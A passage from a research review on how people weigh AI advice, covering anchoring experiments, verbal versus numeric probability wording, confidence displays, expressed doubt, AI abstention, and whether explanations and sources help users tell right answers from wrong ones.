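Unlike the radiologists, who saw probabilities, participants in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues saw only the AI's verdict on whether the person in a photograph was over 21. The 377 participants stated their beliefs before and after each verdict, and in 78.6% of the 60,252 pairs the two beliefs were identical. Participants' beliefs were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% afterwards. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so participants gained less than a third of the accuracy they would have gained by always following it.

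Many of the unchanged beliefs came when the AI confirmed what the participant already thought, so they aren't signs of stubbornness. But participants who mildly disagreed with the AI also moved very little. Those who put the chance that someone was over 21 at 40% to 50%, and then heard from the AI that the person was more likely over 21, raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points on average. The AI gave that verdict for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If the verdict were independent of what the participant had seen, someone who started at 45% should have moved to about 69%.

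The large movements came from people who had been almost sure of the opposite. Those who put the chance at 10% or less went from 2.5% on average to 31.8% after an "over 21" verdict, when the same likelihood ratio would have taken someone from 2.5% to only about 7%. The much larger move may have been sensible. These people often gave extreme probabilities although their judgments were not very accurate, so a first belief of 2.5% probably deserved less trust than Bayes' rule gives it in this calculation. It can be hard to tell whether someone gave a verdict too little weight or was overconfident to begin with.

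The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and showed them its success rates for each age group with every verdict. Both halves updated in much the same way. When asked afterwards, the informed participants put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the others put it at 67%. The information seems to have barely changed what they believed about the AI, so we can learn little from the experiment about how they would have responded if it had. The similar updating may therefore not be further evidence that the weight people give advice responds too little to its quality.

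### Pathologists and AI estimates

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, but with an AI's estimate and visual explanations of it displayed. These percentages are measurements, not probabilities, so the AI's figure works like an ordinary number in a judge-advisor experiment.

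In a regression of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Half the images had a 10-second countdown, which raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but as with the buyer's reserve batch, this didn't guarantee better decisions. Without the countdown, the typical gap between the experts' estimates and the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. But laboratories need to know whether a sample is above or below 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts moved their estimates across this threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

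The experts in this study also seem to have had some ability to recognize bad advice, though they still moved toward it. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. That gap is much wider than in the meta-analysis, and in both cases the more accurate estimate got more than half the weight.

Part of that spread probably has nothing to do with the AI. Experts whose first estimates were badly off would probably have come closer to the truth on a second look anyway, and so closer to an accurate AI. Those who started with good estimates would probably have given similar ones again, which would look like resistance to a bad AI. The true weights are therefore likely to be closer together than 0.74 and 0.30, but no group of experts did the second round without the AI, so there is no way to tell how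 much closer.

### Anchoring or justified trust?

The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.44, which is about what an expert should give to an AI that is roughly as accurate as they are. Rosbach and colleagues treat this shift toward the AI as a measure of anchoring, but a shift is anchoring only if it is larger than the AI's accuracy justifies.

The same problem underlies a dispute about an earlier study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which presented anchoring as one reason why people with AI advice often do worse than they could. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using data about each student and an AI's prediction. Collins, who criticizes the study, stresses that the researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate and chose the 15 training examples to match. In the test, the AI's accuracy was 58%, partly because the researchers had deliberately reversed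 eight of its 36 predictions.

Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction. Those with more time were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign that extra time helped people adjust further from the anchor. In a second experiment, people with AI advice did worse than people without it when the AI was wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring harms joint decisions.

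Collins replies that it was reasonable to follow an AI that the researchers had described as 85% accurate. Suppose a participant thinks a student has a 60% chance of failing, and the AI then predicts a pass. The participant's initial odds of a pass are 0.67. If the AI is right 85% of the time, for passes and failures alike, and uses independent evidence, the odds rise to 0.67 × 0.85/0.15 = 3.8, or 79%, so the participant should switch to "pass". With the AI's real accuracy of 58%, the odds would rise only to 0.92, or 48%, and the participant should stay with "fail". A rational person would therefore have followed many of the wrong predictions because of the false accuracy figure.

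Collins also points out that the groups with AI advice did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Anything that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall performance hardly changed. We also can't tell from people's disagreement with the AI how they reached their answers. They may start from the AI's answer and adjust it, as the anchoring account says, or accept it unless they see a clear reason not to.

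This is a convincing objection to calling the results a bias, but it doesn't rule out anchoring on AI advice. It doesn't apply to the 2017 experiments, because those participants had heard that the advice was useless. Collins also argues that people usually rely on AI too little, since those who adjust the output of a good statistical model often make it worse. The radiology results partly support that view, but they also show that relying more on the AI doesn't fix double counting.

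The remedy depends on why people follow wrong advice. If they overestimate the advisor's accuracy, telling them its true accuracy should help. If they are anchoring, they may be pulled toward the number even when they know exactly how unreliable it is.

An experiment could separate the two by including numbers that participants know to be empty. Suppose four groups each estimate some delivery times and later estimate them again:

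- The first group sees nothing new, which shows how much estimates change on a second attempt.
- The second sees numbers drawn from a lottery drum in front of them.
- The third sees estimates from a poor advisor, with its true accuracy.
- The fourth sees estimates from a good advisor, with its true accuracy.

If people respond only to information, they will give the lottery numbers no weight and give the advisors weight in line with their accuracy. If people anchor, the second group will move toward the lottery numbers more than the first group's changes can explain. The draw should be public because people may otherwise reasonably suspect that the researcher chose the number for a reason. Asking participants how accurate they think each advisor is would reveal cases like the age-guessing experiment, where the accuracy figure hardly changed people's opinion of the AI.

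### Does it help to judge first?

If an AI's answer anchors people, it might help to hide it until they have formed their own view. Judge-advisor experiments always have people answer first, but a chatbot user can ask for an answer before thinking about the question. People who judge first may, however, become attached to their own answer and dismiss good advice.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late advice in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI advised "match" or "mismatch" and was right for 92.5% of the pairs, but participants did not know this figure.

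In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict with the photographs or could ask for it by pressing a key. When they had to ask, they did so in only 26.5% of cases. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. People who had to ask did slightly worse when the AI was right, because they often went without advice that would have helped, and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the latter difference could have been due to chance. People who asked for the verdict tended to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

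In the second experiment, all 77 participants saw the AI's verdict on whether two faces matched. In one of the two conditions, they had to ask if they also wanted a rating of how similar the faces were, from 0% to 100%. They asked in 12.6% of cases, and then followed the verdict less often than usual, whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the verdict. The rating did not improve accuracy in either condition. It was also not a probability, since the AI classed any pair above 60% as a match.

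In the third experiment, 86 people made a decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they switched to the AI's answer 44% of the time. The table compares their mistakes per 1,000 pairs with those they made when they saw the verdict from the start.

| | Verdict shown from the start | Judge first, verdict shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
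| Mistakes when the AI was wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the total was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject correct advice more often. When people saw a correct verdict, they rejected it 41% of the time if they had judged first and about 6% of the time if it was there from the start. But these situations differ, because everyone who saw a correct verdict after judging first had just chosen the opposite answer, while most people who saw it from the start would have agreed with it anyway. Over all pairs, as in the table, people who judged first ended up rejecting correct answers less often.

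They also did worse when the AI was wrong, although the delay was meant to help them in those cases. About a quarter of the time, they had first made the same mistake as the AI, so the system showed them nothing and they had no prompt to reconsider. When they were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 84% of the time. These figures rest on few cases, because the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block.

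Judging first also produces an estimate that the AI hasn't influenced. A formula can then combine it with the AI's estimate, which may help even when people weigh advice badly. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained face examiner's judgments with an algorithm's in this way gave perfect accuracy.

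## Is a percentage better than a word such as "likely"?

A formula can combine a person's estimate with an AI's only if both are numbers, but advisors often express chances in words. Listeners must guess what the speaker meant by a word such as "likely" (a *verbal probability*), and their guesses differ widely. In the second experiment of *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), people gave the percentage they thought best captured an advisor's forecast. Their answers averaged 63% for "likely" and 48% for "unlikely", with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 20 and 27 percentage points.

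Some people may not connect words such as "likely" with numbers at all. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, had 1,202 people read an intelligence analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The analyst wrote that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Of the people who saw only the word, 37% put the analyst's probability at almost exactly 50%, and the median answer was about 50% for both words. The mention of "half" may have prompted some of the 50% answers, but only 6% of the people who saw a range of percentages in the same sentence answered 50%.

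### Printed scales

Organizations try to fix this problem by publishing scales that define each word. Mandel and Irwin tested the scale NATO uses for intelligence reports.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60% to 90% |
| Even chance | 40% to 60% |
| Unlikely | 10% to 40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

"Likely" starts at 60% on NATO's scale but at 55% in the US intelligence rules. The factory buyer, whose cut-off is 60%, could therefore act on NATO's "likely" but not on the American one, which could mean as little as 55%.

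Participants saw NATO's scale before the forecast and could open it again before answering. When the forecast contained only the word, 40% of them gave a best estimate within NATO's range, compared with 69% when it contained the range, with or without the word. People who reopened the scale understood the words better than those who didn't, but not as well as people whose forecast included the numbers.

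Budescu and colleagues (2009) found a similar result in experiments with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers came closer to the panel's intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to each probability word than when they could look them up in a table. Later studies repeated this finding in 24 countries.

Adding a word to a number may even make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when the word "common" was added.

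Several older studies found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Words are easier to produce, speakers often doubt that their audience can handle numbers, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong. Ease is hardly a reason for a chatbot to use words, since it can write "70%" as easily as "likely". Its developer might still prefer forecasts that are harder to prove wrong, but that doesn't help the user.

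### When two advisors both say "likely"

People combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisors each gave a 60% chance, participants typically averaged the forecasts and stayed at 60%. When both advisors said "likely", participants were more inclined to add the forecasts together and conclude that the event was "very likely". The difference appeared for chances above and below 50%, and it extended to consumer decisions.

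If two advisors both start at 50% and then each forecast 60%, the right combined forecast depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. It is 69% if their evidence is separate and 60% if it is the same.

Adding up two "likely" forecasts can even move a listener in the wrong direction. Suppose both advisors start from a base rate of 80%, or odds of 4, and each lowers its estimate to 60%, or odds of 1.5, after a separate piece of bad news. The combined odds are then 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.56, or 36%. Both advisors can truthfully say "likely", but someone who knew everything they knew would call the event unlikely. A listener can work this out from the two percentages and the base rate, but not from the word "likely".

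When two forecasters use the same phrase, whether people's estimates rise or fall depends more on its wording than on the probability it conveys. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, compared "a chance", which draws attention to the event happening, with "not completely certain", which draws attention to it not happening. On average, participants took "a chance" to mean 42% and "not completely certain" to mean 52%. Yet people thought a share price rise more likely after two analysts said there was "a chance" of it than after one did, and less likely after two said it was "not completely certain". Two identical numerical forecasts also raised people's estimates, even when both were 30–40%, but the effect was weaker than for positive phrases such as "a chance".

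People can allow for shared evidence if it is obvious enough. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, asked people to judge a tennis pair's chances of winning after hearing from two scouts. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both had watched both players. In the first of two studies, the scouts always agreed, and participants gave their estimates on a nine-point scale. On average, the second forecast moved estimates 0.38 points closer to the nearer end of the scale if the scouts had separate evidence, and 0.22 points closer if they had the same evidence. The format mattered at least as much. Estimates moved an average of 0.45 points when the forecasts were in words and 0.15 when they were percentages. Whether the scouts shared evidence made about the same difference in both formats.

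Someone who asks three chatbots about a delivery rarely knows exactly where each answer comes from. The chatbots probably learned from much of the same text and may have found the same web page, so three replies of "likely" could all rest on one piece of evidence. Percentages are safer here because people tend to average them, though averaging wastes information if the chatbots found different evidence. The user could ask each chatbot for its main evidence as well as a percentage, and count any repeated evidence only once.

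### Words as recommendations

Words also differ from numbers in what they suggest people should do. Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters lost less credibility after a wrong forecast if they had used a number. But these experiments included only wrong forecasts, nearly all about events with a low stated probability.

Collins and Mandel used a 2 × 2 × 2 design, which means that they varied three things with two options each and so had eight groups. A financial advisor gave either a low or a high probability that a stock would rise substantially, in either words or numbers, and the forecast turned out either right or wrong. The low forecast was "unlikely" or "about a 20% chance", and the high one was "likely" or "about a 70% chance". (The second experiment used 25% and 75%.)

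Participants imagined that they had followed the forecast, investing if it was high and not investing if it was low. They then learned what the stock had done and rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the advisor deserved, and their trust in the advisor. Together, these ratings formed a credibility score. The first experiment, with 258 participants, and the second, with 601, produced the same pattern.

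| Forecast | Stock rose | Stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or a 20–25% chance | Number more credible | Word more credible |
| "Likely" or a 70–75% chance | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy. An advisor who says a stock is "unlikely" to rise therefore gets more credit if it falls, and more blame if it rises, than one who says it has "a 20% chance" of rising. The number is more ambiguous because it also draws attention to a possible gain. At high probabilities, the word and the number both sound like advice to buy.

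Participants' ratings in the second experiment support this. Participants thought words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation, though the difference for "likely" was small enough to be due to chance. Credibility depended heavily on whether a clear recommendation matched the outcome. Once the researchers accounted for this, the size of the forecast's numerical error was barely related to credibility.

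These results show how advisors can protect their reputation, but not which format leads to better decisions. If users judge a chatbot by single outcomes, they may punish good forecasts and reward lucky ones in either format.

Collins and Mandel propose that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving forecasts as numbers and advice as well-reasoned arguments. This would help the buyer. A 70% chance of on-time delivery is a reason to skip the reserve batch at $4,000 but not at $1,000, while "likely" sounds like a reason to skip it at either price. If the advisor says "70%" and separately argues for skipping the reserve because it costs $4,000, a buyer who has found one for $1,000 can still use the forecast and reject the advice.

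The experiments support only part of this proposal, since none of the advisors gave arguments. People can also read a suggestion into a number. In Teigen and colleagues' experiment, people thought that someone who gave a 30–40% chance of a rise was drawing attention more to a rise than to the lack of one. And the proposal reserves arguments for advice, but the reasons behind a forecast can also help listeners, for example to find a false premise or evidence they have already counted.

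### Confidence displayed next to an answer

The words and numbers so far have described events, but a chatbot can also display its answer confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of these displays:

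- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"
- nothing extra

Initial trust was highest with the plain confidence label and lowest with the percentage, but the difference was small, and ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no display. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a detectable difference. Participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources to check them.

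The level of confidence mattered somewhat more. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, almost the same as their average ratings for right and wrong answers, respectively. But the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the display gave no information about correctness. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would benefit from an informative display.

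*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of confidence scores on 184 people solving logic puzzles. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2%. People tended to accept high-confidence advice even when it was wrong, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject correct advice. A confidence score can help a lot, but only if it is accurate, and the scores language models give are often inaccurate.

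Warren and colleagues suggest that developers might err on the side of low confidence, because people lost more trust after a confident error than after a correct answer given with low confidence. That may protect the chatbot's reputation, but judging by the puzzle results, it would also lead users to reject good answers.

Users may also misunderstand an accurate score. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who wanted to know how confident the chatbot was but disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. "There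 is an 85% chance that this answer is correct" would be clearer than "Confidence: 85%".

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Chatbots can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI that was right on half the questions. For two groups, the AI expressed doubt in a randomly chosen half of its answers, using phrases like "I'm not sure, but" for one group and "It's not clear, but" for the other.

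| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI with no expressions of doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 78% | 68% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 75% | 73% |

Having the AI say "I'm not sure" made people agree with it less and answer more questions correctly. The changes for "It's not clear" were smaller and could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, perhaps because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers with no expression of uncertainty. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw those answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI.

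The benefit of expressing doubt depends on how often the AI is wrong. The AI expressed doubt at random, so its doubts didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones and mostly made them more cautious. In the "I'm not sure" group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, random doubts would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For "It's not clear", the effects were 15 and 12 points, and the threshold would be about 57%. These estimates are rough, but they show why a real system should express doubt mainly where it is more likely to be wrong.

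A single percentage doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcomes themselves, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the advisor's knowledge. An advisor might give a delivery a 70% chance of arriving on time because customs delays are hard to predict, or because it has little information about the supplier. In the second case, a buyer who has worked with the supplier for years should rely more on their own judgment.

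People seem to pick up some of this difference from the wording. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed doubt. After "I'm not sure", 21% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% after "It's not clear". People who had seen "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system in future. Even when the AI expressed no doubt about an answer, they caught 44% of its errors, compared with 33% for people who never saw it express doubt. So "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the AI in general, not just of the answers that expressed doubt.

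In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model, and varied how much uncertainty the model expressed. Medium uncertainty led to better performance, more trust and more satisfaction than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate. A developer who relied on such results might make every answer sound moderately unsure. Users might like that, but it wouldn't help them tell which answers to check.

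### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can go further and give no answer when it is too unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's response to later advice. The researchers had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group heard that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input beneficial, but it displayed "No advice available" for two decisions that the researchers chose at random.

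On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those who had seen the AI decline to give advice switched to its recommendation, compared with 38% of those whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, 68% of those who had seen the AI decline switched, compared with 73% of those whose AI always gave advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts get tired of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that breaks from the advice make them more receptive to it.

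Where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for a different but equally good option. This may have annoyed people who had already chosen well, which could explain part of the difference. The AI also declined at random, so better advice doesn't explain why the experts accepted more of it, and an AI that declined for no good reason could gain the same trust.

An AI that declines to give a probability whenever an event is hard to predict would also withhold useful forecasts. A well-supported 50% chance of on-time delivery is enough reason for the buyer to order the reserve batch. The AI should decline when it has no sound basis for a probability, not just because the probability is near 50%.

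### Do people and AI models mean the same thing by "unlikely"?

Even a carefully chosen word will mislead if the model and the reader assign it different probabilities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85%, and the models' added up to 96%. A reader may therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower chance than the model would assign to the word.

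The researchers also asked each model for a word to describe a given number, then separately asked what number that word meant. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. Context can also change a word's meaning. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it described a statement they treated as true. People did this too, but much less.

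A model may not use a word the way it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the average values that people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty. They then had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer test questions using such expressions, and checked whether the human values distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The human values did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

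Duan and colleagues then calculated separate values for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used each expression. An application could use a table of these values to replace the model's words with percentages before the user sees them. The user would no longer have to guess what "likely" means, but the developer would have to check the table again for every new model.

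## Do reasons help people tell good advice from bad?

People can sometimes check a reason, but they can't tell whether a percentage or a word like "likely" is right just by looking at it. The best evidence that people check reasons well comes from experiments on logic and arithmetic puzzles. Groups tend to solve these puzzles better than individuals do, because a member who has the right answer usually persuades the others. The others may be persuaded by that member's argument, or just by how confident the member sounds.

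Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated these two explanations by printing the arguments on paper. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. After each problem, students read another participant's argument for either the right answer or the tempting one. The arguments contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and on paper they had no tone of voice.

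Students who had a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after reading an argument for the right one, while students who had the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for a wrong one.

In the second experiment, 215 people online tried a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that this can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one after reading an argument for it. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched from the right answer to the wrong one. People who had been very sure of their wrong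 answer were about as likely to switch as those who had been less sure.

To test whether people just liked the sound of the winning argument, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer. The old argument for "yes" mentions the same people but is no longer valid, and only 1 of 26 participants with the right answer was persuaded by it.

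Arguments also mattered more than confidence when people talked face to face. In 11 of 22 student groups, at least one member had solved the marriage puzzle alone, and all 11 groups settled on the right answer. In four of those groups, someone with a wrong answer had been the most confident.

People sometimes follow a confident person who is wrong, though. Trouche and colleagues also gave groups of ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but €10 is a tempting answer. Children who had the right answer convinced only 8 of 13 groups, and confident children with a wrong answer often prevailed. The researchers suggest that some children could work out the right answer but couldn't explain why the other answer was wrong. They also cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek of pairs solving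 easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

The conditions also favored reasons. Everyone who resisted a wrong argument had already solved the puzzle, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't have an answer. And the wrong arguments came from people who had made honest mistakes, while a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything.

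### Why forecasts are harder to argue about

The answers to these puzzles are *demonstrable*, meaning that someone who has the answer can show others it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists four conditions for this, drawn from research on groups. People must share a system such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Those who can't solve it must know enough to recognize a correct solution, and those who can must have the skill, motivation and time to explain it.

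A delivery forecast doesn't meet the second condition, because nothing the buyer can learn today proves that the parts will arrive by 1 March. The buyer can check that the parts are in stock, but not that this adds 15 points to the chance of an on-time delivery. The outcome of a single delivery won't show whether the 15 points is right either.

Good arguments for a forecasting method may not persuade people, even when the method is standard. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Stanovich and West, in which participants found arguments for the standard answer to base-rate problems no more convincing than arguments against it. They point out that experts have argued about some of these problems for years and nobody can expect people to discover Bayes' rule on their own.

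Matters of judgment, such as whether a building is beautiful, may have no correct answer to demonstrate. People then have less basis for evaluating an opinion than they do with a puzzle, and they can rely on the speaker's confidence instead. Trouche and colleagues cite research showing that people give more weight to more confident opinions when making numerical estimates. On questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's decisions by weighting each member's answer by their confidence.

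### What people learn from a chatbot's explanation

Most questions people ask chatbots are neither logic puzzles nor pure matters of taste. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and short-answer trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a figure that participants never saw and that the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible replies.

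The researchers measured discrimination by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
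| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who read the explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure," with no explanation. But the long explanations didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

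People responded to how sure the model sounded, so Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers re-analyzed existing responses and did not test this on new people.

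Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who knows the subject or can look up the answer.

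All three models are now obsolete, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But Steyvers and colleagues suggest a cause that could also affect newer models. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to write explanations that sound more convincing than their internal confidence warrants.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

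In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations change how people respond to right and wrong answers. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot got half of the questions wrong. Some of its replies contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

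| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong ones than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Adding sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a useful format should.

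Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.5 whether the answer was right or wrong.

The sources helped, although most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users can't always count on.

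Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted the answers that came with them. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, even though they could have used the explanations to disprove them. They agreed with wrong answers that had consistent explanations 83% of the time. The contradictions arose naturally in just three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

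### Can a story mislead people as a number can?

An explanation may do more than fail to warn people about a wrong answer. It may give them a story that makes the answer harder to reject. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, looked for this effect among 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 clinical cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half of them also saw reasons for the advice, such as the symptoms that pointed to a diagnosis. (Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities, but explanations had effects in the same direction for both.)

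The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis after the advice.

| Students and advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All students, AI right | 87% | 94% |
| All students, AI wrong | 14% | 9% |
| Students who were wrong at first, AI right | 75% | 88% |
| Students who were right at first, AI wrong | 36% | 21% |

The paper gives slightly different sizes for the overall effects in different places, but the directions are the same. Because the AI was right in about 73% of cases, explanations raised the average by about 3 points. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

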